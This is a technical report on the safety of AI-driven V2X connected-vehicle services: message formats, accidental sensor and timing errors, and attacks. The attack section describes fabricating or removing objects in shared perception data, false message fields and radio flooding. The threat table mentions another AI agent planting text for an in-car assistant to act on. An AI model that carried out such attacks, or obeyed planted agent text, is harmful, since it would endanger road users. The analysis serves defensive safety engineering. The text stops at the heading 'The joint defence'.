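# Safety requirements for AI-driven connected-vehicle services

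## What connected vehicles are told, and what they do with it

A connected vehicle is a car, truck or bus that exchanges data by radio with other vehicles, roadside equipment, the phones of pedestrians and cyclists, and servers on the mobile network. Engineers call this vehicle-to-everything (V2X) communication. Its main purpose is safety. Solid objects block a car's own cameras, radar and lidar (which measures distance with laser pulses), so these sensors don't detect a queue beyond a crest or a child behind a parked van until late. A radio message can carry that information around the obstacle.

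A consultation paper from India's telecom regulator distinguishes four modes of vehicle communication, according to Hindustan Times' *TRAI pushes for tech that enables real-time accident alerts, traffic monitoring*. Cars transmit directly to each other, as when a car brakes hard some 400 metres ahead and alerts the cars behind it. Traffic signals and road signs broadcast to approaching cars. Pedestrians' and cyclists' devices exchange data with nearby vehicles. Cars also connect to cloud services over 4G and 5G.

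A car that brakes because of a message relies on a sensor, software and a radio that another company built and that the car's maker has probably never inspected. 5GAA, an association of carmakers, telecom operators and technology firms, treats this as the central difficulty. Its *Safety Treatment in V2X Applications Phase 2* (2025) points out that different parties often develop the parts of a V2X system independently, and that a vehicle needs grounds for trusting remote information before it makes an emergency stop in response. The station that produces a message is the sender, and the vehicle that uses it is the receiver. The two errors that matter most are false messages, which report a hazard that does not exist, and missed messages, where a real hazard goes unreported.

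### The messages

Standards fix the format of each message so that cars from different makers can decode each other's transmissions. The main European message types appear in *Intelligent Transport Systems (ITS); Vehicular Communications; Basic Set of Applications; Release 2* (2024), a technical report from ETSI, the European telecommunications standards body. The table adds the American counterpart, cloud services, and the places where a learned component (one whose behaviour comes from training on data) has likely shaped the content.

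| Message | Usual sender | Content | Learned components behind it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Awareness message (CAM in Europe, BSM in the United States) | Every equipped vehicle, up to ten times a second | Its own position, speed and heading | Usually none |
| Event message (DENM) | A vehicle or roadside unit, when a hazard arises | Type and place of the hazard | Sometimes, if a camera supplies the trigger |
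| Signal message (SPaT and MAP) | A roadside unit at a junction | State and timing of the lights; layout of the lanes | Sometimes, to predict when a traffic-responsive light will change |
| Collective perception message (CPM) | A vehicle or roadside unit with sensors | A list of objects that those sensors detected | Nearly always |
| Cloud service | A server | Hazards worked out from many vehicles' data | Often |

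Pedestrians and cyclists who carry a suitable device can send their own awareness message, the VAM. Most carry none, and most cars on the road have no V2X radio either. ETSI expects this mixture to last because vehicles stay in service for ten to fifteen years, so it wants connected stations to detect unconnected road users and report them through collective perception. This message type relies most heavily on a learned component, because the sender reports on others instead of itself.

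Cloud services differ in that no single station is the source of a message. Audi's *Swarm data improves car-to-X service “Local Hazard Information”* describes a typical service in which cars estimate the road's grip from the slip of their wheels and upload the estimates. A server processes them and warns drivers further back of ice. If one car's estimate is wrong, the server may average out the error or pass it on to every driver who uses the service.

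### Two examples

Two services will serve as examples throughout.

In the hard-braking warning scenario, a car on a motorway is followed by a truck and then a second car. The first car brakes hard. The driver of the second car can't see past the truck, and so learns of the braking only when the truck's brake lights come on. With V2X, the first car broadcasts an event message, which the second car receives almost at once.

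The other service uses a roadside camera at a town junction. A pedestrian is about to step out from behind a parked van. An approaching car has no line of sight to the pedestrian, but the camera does, and a roadside unit broadcasts the pedestrian's position in a collective perception message.

The braking car measures its own deceleration, which ordinary electronics can do well, whereas the roadside camera has to find a person in an image. But the car's warning can also depend on a learned component. Autocar Pro's *Volkswagen's local hazard warning Car2X safety tech wins Euro NCAP award* lists automatic emergency braking among the events that trigger a Volkswagen's warning to others, and automatic emergency braking usually relies on a learned detector. If that detector mistakes a shadow for an obstacle, the car brakes unnecessarily and then correctly reports that it is braking.

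### From the camera to the brakes

*Cooperative Safety Intelligence over V2X Networks* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) surveys the field as a loop of sensing, perception and decision, with network delays and losses affecting every stage. The pedestrian message is the better example to follow because it passes through more of that loop than the braking message does.

The camera records an image. A neural network, trained on many labelled pictures of streets, returns a set of boxes, each with a class ("pedestrian", "cyclist", "car") and a score. Software discards the boxes whose score falls below a threshold. Someone has to choose that threshold, and a lower one misses fewer real pedestrians but lets through more false ones. A tracking program then links the boxes from one image to the next to calculate how fast and in which direction each pedestrian is walking, and converts positions in the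 image into positions on the map.

Next, the roadside unit writes the object's type, position and speed, the time of measurement and an estimate of accuracy into standard fields. It does not send the image, which keeps the message small but prevents the receiver from checking the image for detection errors. Those errors appear in the same format as correct detections.

Other designs share more. A sender can transmit raw sensor data, or "features", the arrays of numbers that a neural network computes on the way to its answer. Zhang and colleagues report that sharing features computed from lidar data significantly improves three-dimensional detection on research datasets. But sharing features in effect joins the sender's and receiver's networks into one learned component linked by radio, which makes safety harder to judge. A person can compare a list of objects with what was really in the street,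 but features mean little outside the networks that produce and use them.

Before sending a message, the roadside unit signs it with a short code computed from the content and a secret key that only this unit holds. The receiver checks the code with a matching public key, which a certificate from a recognised authority ties to an authorised station. A successful check shows that the key holder sent the message and that nobody altered it on the way, but not that the content is true. If the detector mistakes a litter bin for a pedestrian, the message reporting that pedestrian still has a valid signature. ETSI therefore places the main operational risk after the signature check, in messages that come from a defective source or from an attack on the receiver.

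According to *A milestone for greater road safety*, Volkswagen's cars use a radio technology related to Wi-Fi that reaches up to 800 metres and needs no mobile network. In the United States, the FCC's *Second Report and Order* moves road-safety radio to C-V2X, a family of standards developed from mobile telephony and also used in China. The two kinds of radio cannot decode each other's transmissions, so a car needs the kind used by whatever it is communicating with, or both.

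The receiving car verifies the message's signature, decodes the fields and checks whether the hazard is relevant to its own path. It then tries to match the reported pedestrian with objects its own sensors have detected, a step called fusion. If the car's camera also detects the pedestrian, the two observations support each other, but if the pedestrian is behind the van, the car has nothing to match. The message is therefore most useful when the car cannot confirm it independently, which causes much of the difficulty in making these services safe.

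Finally, software predicts whether the two paths will cross, estimates the time to collision, and issues a warning, applies the brakes or does neither. The car's own detector is a learned component, and the fusion and prediction may be too. The pedestrian service can therefore have learned components at both the sending and receiving ends, trained by different companies on different data. ETSI allows a remote station's message to trigger a vehicle's automatic emergency brake, and leaves the receiving vehicle responsible for using or ignoring a message.

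### Inform, warn or control

A service can use the same message to inform the driver, warn the driver or control the vehicle. Information is useful but not urgent, such as notice of roadworks two kilometres ahead. A warning demands the driver's immediate attention. Control changes the vehicle's speed or path. One product may move between these uses. For example, the Volkswagen warnings that Autocar Pro describes appear as information until the situation becomes critical.

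Engineers want software to apply the brakes because it can react faster than a warned driver. At 50 km/h a car covers about 14 metres a second, and on a dry road, braking at 7 metres per second squared, it needs another 14 metres to stop. A driver who takes a second and a half to react to a warning travels 21 metres before braking and stops after about 35. Software that applies the brakes within half a second stops the car in about 21. If the message about the pedestrian arrives when the car is 30 metres away, the warned driver hits the pedestrian at reduced speed, while the automatic system stops in time. *It starts with a signal* (2025), from Volkswagen's software company CARIAD, cites a simulation of real crash situations in which partial braking in response to V2X messages prevented 80% of the crashes. The figure is simulated and comes from an interested party, though it is hardly surprising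 that automatic braking would reduce crashes.

Errors are also more dangerous when a service controls the car. In an information service, a false message only displays a needless icon. In a warning service, it makes the driver look up and perhaps brake, and after enough false warnings the driver may switch the function off. In a control service, it can make the car brake on a clear road with another car close behind. Missed messages also become more dangerous as automation increases. A driver who misses out on a warning is still watching the road, much as they would be in a car without V2X, but at higher levels of automation the driver has partly or wholly stopped watching.

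The requirements depend on what the receiver does with the message. This is a problem for broadcasting, because the roadside unit sends one message to every car in range and cannot determine which cars will display it and which will brake. 5GAA concludes that senders must follow suitable rules when they create the information. A service with "warning" in its name may still need functional safety treatment. An earlier 5GAA analysis under ISO 26262 found that emergency brake warning does, as does automated valet parking. The hazard rating determines how strict that treatment has to be.

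The industry is moving from warning drivers towards controlling vehicles. 5GAA's *Annual Report 2025* (2026) sets out a roadmap from driver warning through driver assistance to cooperative driving, in which vehicles negotiate manoeuvres with one another, and places its members' current work mainly at the warning stage. Consumer crash-safety ratings may speed up this shift. China's 2027 programme is exploring V2X-triggered warnings, and Europe's roadmap for 2029 considers V2X in tests of systems that intervene.

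### The main standards

Four international documents cover different parts of the safety work. ISO 26262 covers functional safety, the absence of unreasonable risk from malfunctions of electrical and electronic systems, such as a memory fault that corrupts a received position. ISO 21448 covers the safety of the intended functionality (SOTIF), which concerns systems that work as built but are still not good enough, such as a detector that misses a pedestrian in dark clothes. ISO/PAS 8800 covers the safety of artificial intelligence in road vehicles, including learned components. ISO/SAE 21434 covers cybersecurity engineering, which includes protection against attackers who try to make the receiver act on false information.

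All four standards are for road vehicles, so they don't cover the pole-mounted camera or the server in the pedestrian example.

### What is on the road in late 2026

V2X warnings are in everyday use in Europe. CARIAD counted 2.3 million Volkswagen vehicles produced with the technology by December 2025. In April 2026 Traffic Technology Today quoted a Toyota engineer as saying that Europe's roads had 2.5 million equipped vehicles of all makes and around 3,000 roadside units. If both counts are right, Volkswagen made nearly all the equipped vehicles. Volkswagen also reports more than 1,000 equipped roadworks trailers in Germany and roadside units throughout the Austrian motorway network. The European Commission's *Implementation of Directive 2010/40/EU* (2026) confirms that several countries run operational services to common specifications.

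A mild form of control is also on sale there. Volkswagen's optional Travel Assist can slow the car for the end of a queue that is not yet visible. More ambitious uses remain in trials. For example, on the Italian motorway sections in CINEA's *Improving safety and efficiency*, partners link roadside and vehicle messages to the control of truck platoons and automated cars. Of the two running examples, the hard-braking warning is already on sale to European drivers, while pedestrian protection in towns is still mostly in pilots, although roadside units can already warn of people on the road. 5GAA has run pilots in Malaga, Berlin and, in 2025, Paris, and is now working out who would pay for a permanent service.

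The United States is at an earlier stage. Three federally funded sites, in Arizona, Texas and Utah, have to prove that their systems are ready before they receive money for the next phase. The US Department of Transportation's *V2X Accelerator Reaches Critical Milestone* reports that Texas and Utah held their demonstrations in July and August 2026, with Arizona's due later in the year. Both demonstrations included red-light warnings and the detection of pedestrians and other vulnerable road users, using carmakers' own vehicles and retrofitted ones. The scale is small, with the Arizona grant covering 750 physical and virtual roadside units and about 400 vehicle units, according to RCR Wireless News' *DoT releases national V2X plan*.

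China has built the most roadside equipment, but few of its cars can use it. TechInsights' *China C-V2X* (2026), a March market analysis, reports full coverage in 20 cities and over 11,000 roadside units, but fewer than 30 mass-production models with a C-V2X radio and a vehicle penetration of around 4% in 2025. An expert in China Daily's *Smart cars, roads and online cloud integration urged to improve safety* concedes that cost to both carmakers and governments is part of the reason. According to Internet Info Agency (2026), a draft standard for roadside equipment in the 20 pilot cities covers ten functions considered ready for wide use. One is cooperative automated emergency collision avoidance, a control-level function, but so few cars are equipped that hardly any drivers could have it yet.

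## How the information goes wrong without an attacker

Dirt on a lens, a clock that runs fast or a badly parked van can each lead to a wrong message. An attacker can cause most of the same errors, but an analyst who looks only for attackers will miss the everyday causes. The table lists the accidental errors roughly in order from the sensor to the receiving car.

| Error | Where it arises | What reaches the receiver |
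|---|---|---|
| Missed object | Sensor or detector | A list without that object |
| Invented object | Detector | A well-formed report of something that isn't there |
| Wrong class | Detector | A real object with the wrong label, such as a pedestrian labelled as a cyclist |
| Overconfident score | Detector or tracker | A poor estimate with a small stated error |
| Position error | Calibration or satellite positioning | A real object in the wrong place |
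| Clock error | Sender's or receiver's clock | A message that seems newer or older than it is |
| Delay | Processing or radio | An old position |
| Loss | Radio | A gap in a regular series, or nothing at all |
| Double counting | Relaying and fusion | One object that appears as two, or one observation that counts as two |

### Sensor and detector

*VALISENS* (Wan, Gupta and colleagues, 2025) describes a real system much like the pedestrian service, with cameras, lidar and radar at a public junction in Dresden that report to test vehicles. Leaves, dirt, fog, sun glare, dead pixels and a lens that drifts out of calibration can all degrade such sensors. The team repeatedly heated and cooled automotive cameras and found no significant gradual loss of sharpness or calibration, so they monitor for anomalies such as a blocked lens. Without such monitoring, a camera with a leaf over half its view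 keeps producing messages in the normal format.

The detector also adds errors. Guo, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *When Autonomous Vehicle Meets V2X Cooperative Perception*, compared what a car detects alone with what it detects using shared data. They counted missed objects, misplaced objects and false detections, and distinguished errors that the shared data introduced from errors that it failed to correct. An introduced error is harder to defend in a safety argument, because the car would have detected the object correctly, or not reported a false one, without V2X.

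Their counts suggest that cameras misplace or invent vehicles more often than they miss them. On OPV2V, a simulated dataset of vehicles, they tested a design that shares lists of objects, as collective perception messages do. With cameras, it averaged 6.0 misplaced, 4.5 invented and 0.6 missed vehicles per frame, compared with 0.1, 2.3 and 0.3 with lidar. A camera has to infer distance from a flat image, so it often finds the object but puts it in the wrong place.

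A wrong object class matters because the receiver uses the class to predict movement. In *CoSel*, Li, Que and colleagues (2026) built a simulated car that gives walking pedestrians extra protection. In addition to using its learned predictions, the car assumes that each pedestrian may keep walking at the observed speed. When they removed this rule, collisions occurred in 26 of 72 short test scenarios, up from 19. A pedestrian whom the detector labels as a cyclist would lose that protection.

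An overconfident accuracy estimate is harder to notice. ETSI's *Collective Perception Service* (2023), the specification of the collective perception message, requires the sender to state an accuracy for every position and speed at a confidence level of 95%, so the true value should lie within the stated range 95% of the time. A receiver that combines two estimates usually weights each by the inverse square of its stated error. Suppose the car's own estimate has an error of 1 m and the roadside unit reports an error of 0.25 m. The roadside estimate then gets 16 times the weight, or 94% of the total. If its real error is also 1 m, it should have got half.

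### Position and time

A roadside camera can report wrong positions if its mount shifts. For example, suppose a camera 6 m above the road uses the downward angle to a pedestrian to calculate their distance. If the pole tilts by only 0.2 degrees, every pedestrian 40 m away appears about 1 m too near or too far until someone recalibrates the camera.

The braking car gets its position from satellites, and Zhang and colleagues point out that tall buildings and tunnels block or reflect the signals. If lanes are 3.5 m wide, a position error of 2 m can make a car in the middle of its lane appear to be in the next one, so the receiving car may ignore a real hazard or brake for a car that isn't in its way.

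The U.S. Department of Transportation reports that in a pilot in Tampa, Florida, phones could not distinguish a pedestrian who stepped into the street from one who stood on the sidewalk. This caused so many false alarms that the operators withheld the warnings and used two lidar sensors near the crosswalk instead.

If an object is moving, an error in its measurement time causes an error in its estimated position. ETSI requires the sender to report when each object was measured, accounting for any time the sensor or fusion software spent on processing. If an implementation instead timestamps the object when the detector finishes, 0.15 s of processing goes unrecorded. Similarly, if the roadside clock is 0.3 s ahead of the car's, a measurement that is 0.3 s old appears current to the car.

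Receivers correct for known delay by estimating each object's current position from the delayed data. Wan and colleagues do this by assuming constant velocity, which works for a car at a steady speed but less well for the two running examples. A car that starts to brake at 7 m/s² loses 2.1 m/s in 0.3 s, and a pedestrian can stop at the kerb in about the same time.

### Radio and receiver

Delay and loss tend to worsen together as the signal weakens, for instance when a building stands between sender and receiver. The receiver can detect a lost awareness message because these messages arrive in a regular series. A hard-braking event message arrives unannounced, so if it is lost, the following car can't detect the loss and gets no warning from the message until the sender repeats it.

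Double counting arises when stations pass on information they received from other stations. Suppose the roadside unit reports a pedestrian to two cars. The second car adds the pedestrian to its own list and broadcasts that list to the first. The first car now has two reports based on the same camera image. If its software treats them as independent measurements, its estimate of the position error shrinks by a factor of the square root of two, for example from 1 m to 0.7 m, and its confidence that the pedestrian exists rises. If the roadside unit misclassified a litter bin as a pedestrian, the relayed report seems to confirm the mistake.

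The message format helps only partly. A sender can label its data as an aggregate but doesn't have to link each object to the sensors that detected it. Object numbers aren't enough either, because each sender assigns its own at random and replaces them whenever it changes its pseudonym, the temporary identity that protects a driver's privacy.

The opposite mistake is to count one pedestrian as two. Li and colleagues' method merges a shared detection with the car's own only if both have the same class and lie close together, so a wrong label or a large position error makes the car register a second pedestrian who isn't there.

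Finally, a receiver can draw the wrong conclusion from a correct message. *Safety Impact Assessment of THEA Connected Vehicle Pilot Safety Applications* (Lam, Chupp and colleagues, 2022) evaluated the alerts in the Tampa pilot, where more than 800 equipped vehicles drove for 16 months. Its criteria for separating valid alerts from invalid ones include examples of this error, such as alerts about a car on an overpass above the driver's road, a car slowing on an adjacent road and a pedestrian crossing two blocks away. Field data on the running examples accumulated slowly in the pilot, where 17 of 8,073 alerts concerned hard braking and 12 concerned pedestrians.

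### Stale, fresh but wrong, absent

The receiver can observe an error's effect on the messages that arrive, but not its cause. *LAST-V2X* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a method for testing V2X safety functions, therefore distinguishes three types of failure by what the receiver can notice.

Information is stale when it is older than the service's age limit. The receiver calculates a message's age by subtracting its timestamp from the current time. In the hard-braking example, the truck might block the radio signal so that the newest awareness message from the first car is 0.8 s old. If that exceeds the limit, the software can disregard the message, rely on the car's own sensors and tell the driver that the warning is unavailable.

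Fresh but wrong information has a current timestamp but false content. For example, a traffic light turns red, but a fault has frozen the roadside unit's data at green. The unit keeps broadcasting green with a new timestamp each time, so its messages pass an age check. A car that relies on them may drive into the junction. The misplaced pedestrian and the litter bin are also examples of fresh but wrong information.

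Information is absent when no message was ever sent. A car without V2X approaching from a side street transmits nothing, so a receiver has no message to check and no gap in a series to notice. This happens without any fault, and it is normal because most cars still lack V2X.

The same fault can cause different types of error. A delayed message is stale if the clocks are right, but a clock error can make it appear fresh even though it is wrong. Losing an awareness message leaves the receiver with stale information, while losing an event message leaves it with no information about the event. An analyst should therefore ask whether the receiver could detect each error in the table and what information it would need to do so.

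### From 0.3 seconds and 1 metre to a wrong decision

In the roadside-camera example, two modest errors can combine to cause a crash. A car 4.5 m long approaches at 50 km/h and is 30 m from the point where a pedestrian is about to cross. At constant speed, its front reaches that point after 2.2 s and its rear clears it after 2.5 s. The pedestrian is 2.5 m from the car's path and walks towards it at 1.5 m/s. The software applies the brakes if it predicts that the pedestrian will enter the path before the rear of the car has passed.

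The receiver uses the pedestrian's position 0.3 s after it was measured but treats it as current. The pedestrian walks 0.45 m in that time. The tilted camera also places the pedestrian 1 m too far from the road.

| Errors in the message | Apparent distance from the car's path | Expected to enter the path after | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2.5 m | 1.7 s | Brake |
| 0.3 s delay | 2.95 m | 2.0 s | Brake |
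| 1 m position error | 3.5 m | 2.3 s | Brake |
| Both | 3.95 m | 2.6 s | Continue |

The delay or the tilt alone does not change the decision. With both, the software predicts that the car will have passed before the pedestrian arrives, but the pedestrian is already in the car's path when the car gets there. Later messages don't correct the prediction because they contain the same two errors.

The car's own camera detects the pedestrian too late to prevent a collision. If the van hides the pedestrian until they are 1 m from the car's path, the car is 16 m away when they appear. With a reaction time of half a second and braking at 7 m/s², it hits the pedestrian at about 29 km/h. If it had responded to a correct message at 30 m, it would have stopped about 9 m short.

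The delay is the easier error to correct. With a correct timestamp, the receiver can move the pedestrian's reported position forward by 0.45 m, which restores the third row's result and the right decision. It can't correct the 1 m error, because nothing in the message reveals it. It could add a safety margin and brake whenever the two paths come within, say, half a second of each other, but then it would also brake for many people who would have crossed safely behind the car. If the camera tilted the other way, the reported position of someone waiting at the kerb would be in the road, and the car would brake unnecessarily.

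### "No object reported" and "seen to be empty"

A collective perception message may list no pedestrians near a crossing because the street is empty, because the camera's view is blocked, or because the detector missed someone. The sender may also have detected a pedestrian and left them out, since ETSI's rules do not put every known object into every message. The receiver therefore has to keep track of objects from earlier messages. Each message states the sender's total number of known objects, which can show that the list is incomplete but not where the omitted objects are.

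The format has optional fields for the area that a sensor covers and for the sender's confidence that it correctly detects both objects and unoccupied space there. Without this information, a receiver cannot tell from an empty object list whether the street is empty.

A blind spot can still hide the difference. If a camera is 6 m up a pole and a delivery van 2.5 m high parks with its far side 20 m from the pole, a child 1.1 m tall is completely hidden up to 8 m behind the van. The sender can indicate that its stated confidence doesn't apply in such blind spots. The receiver then has to work out where they are by drawing lines from the camera past the corners of each reported object.

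This calculation works only if the message includes the van. If the detector missed it, the receiver marks no hidden area behind it and treats that space as visible and empty. The risk is greatest with objects that the detector was never trained to recognise. Li and colleagues note that their detectors miss cones, barriers and debris, which were not among the training classes. A tall construction barrier, like a van, can hide a child.

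The receiver is unlikely to catch the mistake. Ansari, Monteuuis and colleagues (2021) observe in *V2X Misbehavior and Collective Perception Service* that a car can check a claim of free space only once it has a direct view of that space. A second station viewing the space from another angle could help, but when the radio channel is busy, rules against redundancy lead stations to omit objects that others have already reported.

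The safe course is to treat the absence of a hazard report as no information. Hasan, Shakeri and Westphal, in *Leveraging External Hazard Data to Safeguard Automated Driving System*, propose an automated car that slows down gently when it receives a hazard report and leaves emergency braking to its own sensors. They consider what happens when the hazard doesn't exist, goes unreported, or is nearer or farther than reported, and argue that the car is never less safe than one without the reports. For an unreported hazard, this holds because the car drives just as it would without the reporting system. The claim would fail for a car that passed a parked van faster because no hazard had been reported, and the argument doesn't cover a car that brakes hard in response to a message alone.

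### Measured effects

Researchers mainly measure the effects of these errors with detection tests and driving tests. Detection tests compare the objects a system reports with the real ones and usually score it by average precision (AP), which is high when the system finds the real objects and reports few false ones. "AP at 0.5" counts an object as found if the overlap between the reported and true boxes is at least half of the total area they cover. Driving tests let the system control a simulated car and count the crashes.

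Guo and colleagues ran a driving test in V2Xverse, a simulation platform in which roadside units share data with a car. They kept only the routes the car completed without a violation with perfect perception. They then added either a delay of 500 to 1,000 ms or a combination of position errors of up to 0.6 m along each axis and rotation errors of up to 0.6 degrees. The table gives the percentage of routes with a collision.

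| What the car receives | No added error | Delay | Position error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw sensor data | 26.3 | 31.6 | 42.1 |
| Lists of objects | 26.3 | 36.8 | 31.6 |
| Features (F-Cooper) | 31.6 | 31.6 | 42.1 |
| Features (V2X-ViT) | 26.3 | 42.1 | 26.3 |
| Nothing (car alone) | 36.8 | – | – |

All four cooperative systems did better than the car on its own when the data were good. With added errors, three of them crashed more often than the car alone in at least one condition. The system that shares lists of objects, which is the closest to today's standard messages, lost its whole advantage in collisions under delay. However, every rate in the table is a multiple of one nineteenth, which suggests that only 19 routes remained and that one route changes a rate by 5.3 percentage points. The ranking of the systems could easily change in a larger test.

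The team's statistical analysis supports the view that misplaced objects are dangerous. With position error added, the odds of a violation were 17% higher for each additional case in which shared data misplaced an object that the car alone had located correctly. One crash they illustrate closely resembles the worked example. The car stops for a hidden pedestrian when the data are good, but with a position error it misjudges the pedestrian's location and fails to slow down in time.

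Other studies report much smaller effects. *DATA* (2025) is a detection method tested on DAIR-V2X-C, a set of real recordings from vehicles and roadside sensors. Its AP at 0.5 fell by 3.46% as the delay rose from 100 to 500 ms, the smallest drop among the methods compared. Simpler designs, which share raw data or object lists, do worse. *CoST* (2025) reports a notable decline in their detection under delay on the real-world dataset V2V4Real. *Defer to Plan* (2026) measured the average distance between the software's planned path and a reference path, rather than detection or crashes. A delay of 600 ms increased this distance by 2.34%, and the strongest position noise tested increased it by 4.01%, from 0.599 to 0.623 m.

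These averages probably understate the danger, because shared data rarely matter in ordinary driving. Li and colleagues examined 7,158 causes of braking in the V2Xverse training data. The car could see 97.7% of them itself, and none was a road user ahead that only the roadside unit could see. A system can therefore score well on average and still fail in the few seconds when the car needs the roadside unit. Most of these tests also vary one error at a time. *CoAnchor* (2026) more realistically combines errors, for instance a 200 ms delay with 0.6 m and 0.6 degrees of position noise.

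An unfamiliar location can reduce detection accuracy as much as a poor radio link. On *UrbanIng-V2X* (2025), a dataset recorded at three junctions in Ingolstadt, lidar-based cooperative detectors lost 14.0 points of mean AP at 0.5 at junctions they had not been trained on. The loss can be smaller in simulation. *CoopDiff* (2026) lost 4.55% of its AP at 0.5 when tested on a digital copy of Culver City after training on other simulated towns, the smallest drop of any method in that comparison. The height and angle of the sensor also matter. *Scaling Datasets for Multi-Sensor, Multi-Agent, and Multi-Domain Learning in Autonomous Systems* (2026) trained and tested detectors across vehicle and roadside viewpoints and found that detection depends significantly on how well the training and test viewpoints match, though less so for lidar than for cameras. An operator who installs the same detector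 at many junctions should expect its performance to vary between them.

Li and colleagues tested how a car performs when it depends entirely on the roadside unit to detect pedestrians, by removing every pedestrian from the car's own camera and lidar data in the 72 scenarios. Their system, which uses shared detections to choose among the paths that the car's planner proposes, crashed in 19 scenarios, compared with 17 when the car's sensors were intact. CoDriving, which feeds shared features into a learned planner, crashed in 32, up from 19. The planner without any shared data crashed in 50. How the receiver uses a message can apparently matter as much as the message itself. But the simulated roadside data arrived without delay or added position error, so the result of 19 depends on a better radio link and a better-calibrated camera than a real junction is likely to have.

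## How the information can be manipulated

An attacker can deceive a receiver by taking control of the software in one station whose messages other cars already accept. This station could be the attacker's own car. Every false message it sends then has a valid signature, so the attacker doesn't have to break any cryptography.

### Setting out the threats

A useful threat record separately states who can get a message accepted, what they control, what the receiver will wrongly believe, and what else must be true for someone to get hurt. ISO/SAE 21434 requires a similar separation. *Agent2Agent Threats in Safety-Critical LLM Assistants* (Stappen, Turan and colleagues, 2026) argues that well-known lists of AI threats mix methods of attack with their consequences, so engineers can't tell whether a list is complete. For example, replaying an old message is a method, while needless braking is a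 consequence that many other methods could also cause.

| Attacker | What they control | What the receiver may wrongly believe |
|---|---|---|
| Someone who alters the software of their own car | The fields of its messages | A car ahead is braking hard, or there is a car where there is none |
| The same person, where cars share sensor data or features | That data, with a copy of the detection model to practise on | An object has appeared, disappeared or moved |
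| An intruder in a roadside unit | Everything the unit sends or leaves out | The light is green, or nobody is behind the van |
| An intruder in a cloud service | The hazards that every subscriber receives | A whole road is icy, or free of ice |
| Someone who places objects or disturbs satellite signals near an honest sender | What the sender's own sensors measure | The same error that the sender makes |
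| Someone with a radio transmitter nearby | Delay and loss | Nothing has changed since the last message |
| Another AI agent with a valid account | Text that an in-car assistant reads | Whatever the text states |

The owner of a car with altered software could send a false hard-braking warning. A car behind might receive it, brake on a clear motorway, and be hit by a truck. This requires the receiving car to brake because of a message alone, or its driver to overreact to the warning. An intruder could also delete the pedestrian from the roadside camera's object list, and an approaching car that takes the empty list to mean the street is clear would not slow down.

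An analyst can reuse the list of accidental errors here, but attacks differ from faults in how often they occur and when. In the tilted-camera example, the car continued towards the pedestrian because of a delay combined with a 1 m position error. An intruder could cause the same decision by changing only the reported walking speed, from 1.5 m/s to 1.0 m/s. The software would then calculate that the pedestrian will reach the car's path after 2.5 s, just after the rear of the car has passed. A fault would produce that error at that moment only by chance, but an attacker can choose the field, the size of the error and the moment. Error rates measured in normal operation therefore cannot be used to estimate how often attacks will occur.

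Attackers can also target the radio link. Tine, Aldeen and colleagues (2025) tested this on real C-V2X equipment running a forward-collision warning. They used floods of data and oversized awareness messages that complied with the protocol. A receiver that discards only badly formed messages would not reject them.

### False fields in standard messages

*Attack Injection to Vehicle Reactions* (Gaber, Wahid and colleagues, 2026) presents a library of 76 attack types for the European message formats. Nineteen falsify a car's heading or rate of turn, 18 its length or width, and another 18 its position, speed or acceleration. The rest replay old data, flood the channel, invent vehicles or identities, or target specific warning functions. The study also simulated the traffic, so that cars reacted to the messages and then broadcast their changed movements, whereas most earlier work tested whether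 a detector could find false messages in a recording.

Each run simulated an hour with 1,870 vehicles. Of these, 374 were attackers and 150 were honest vehicles that reacted to messages. False data on speed and motion led to the most collisions, 105 compared with 66 in the run without attacks. In one case a stationary car reported a speed of 46 m/s. The car behind accelerated to follow it and hit it at 24 km/h.

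The other nine attack runs ended with 60 to 76 collisions. The team used a single traffic scenario and fixed random seeds, so differences that small mean little. The collision counts are also hard to apply to real roads, because one vehicle in five was an attacker and the simulator's usual check for a safe following speed was off while a car acted on a message. A real car's radar would probably have kept it from driving into a stationary car straight ahead.

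False hard-braking messages led to only seven speed commands in the two runs that included them, but few cars in the simulation could react. When such messages do matter, they may be hard to detect. Ka, Yeke and colleagues (2026) note in *MIRAGE* that existing detectors apply generic plausibility checks to every awareness message. These checks raise false alarms in normal driving and miss an attacker whose invented positions and speeds are consistent with one another.

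In one sequence in Gaber and colleagues' simulation, a stationary attacker reported that it was accelerating. Car A, waiting behind, began to move and correctly broadcast its own movement. Car B received A's message and set off as well. No check on A's message could have revealed that an attack had caused A's movement, because the message was true and its sender was honest.

### Invented and removed objects: the 2024 study

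Falsifying raw sensor data or features takes more skill than changing a number in a message, and until 2024 it was unclear whether anyone could do it fast enough to matter. An earlier attack on shared features created about 56 false objects per frame, which is easy to notice, and it hit a chosen location only 14 to 22% of the time. *On Data Fabrication in Collaborative Vehicular Perception* (Zhang, Jin and colleagues, 2024) presents attacks meant to make one chosen object appear or disappear.

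The study assumes an attacker who has a valid identity and fully controls one car in a group that shares lidar data. Since every car runs the same detection model, the attacker also has a copy of it, though attacks on raw data don't need one. The attacker can't alter other cars' messages. Timing is the hardest condition, because cars combine their data about ten times a second and the attacker can't wait for the victim's latest scan. The team therefore prepared each piece of false data one scan ahead. Preparing false features took 89 ms on an in-car computer, within the 100 ms cycle.

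They tested each attack in 300 simulated scenarios with three to five connected cars and a target less than 30 m from the victim.

| What the cars share | Success in inventing an object | Success in removing an object |
|---|---|---|
| Raw lidar data | 86.0% | 87.3% |
| Features | 90.0% | 99.3% |
| Lists of objects | 98.7% | 0.3% |

An attack that added a false object counted as a success if the object overlapped the intended location at all, while an attack that removed a real object counted only if no detected object remained there. Even with a tenth of all shared data lost, every attack succeeded at least 60% of the time. Pedestrians were easier to remove than cars because they return few laser points and the detector assigns them lower confidence even without an attack.

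The last row is the most relevant to the services on sale today, because their messages contain at most lists of objects. Inventing an object only requires adding an entry to the list. Removing one nearly always failed, because any honest car that could see the object reported it. But only the roadside unit can see the pedestrian hidden behind the van. If an attacker controls that unit, no other observer can report the pedestrian, so the 0.3% figure is not reassuring in this case.

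For the study's real-vehicle tests, the team drove three cars with lidar and C-V2X radios through eight five-second scenarios at Mcity, a test track in Michigan. They recorded the data and replayed it with the false data added. Attacks on raw data made nonexistent objects appear in 87% of frames and real objects disappear in 79%. For attacks on features, the figures were 92% and 95%.

The team also examined how Apollo, Baidu's automated driving software, would respond. During a right turn on green, a fake vehicle crossing the car's path made Apollo stop and give way. In a merge from a parking place, the attack on raw data hid an approaching vehicle for the first 45 of 50 frames. The vehicle reappeared too late, and Apollo reported a collision. The tests used recorded drives, so no physical car braked or crashed because of the false data.

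### The joint defence

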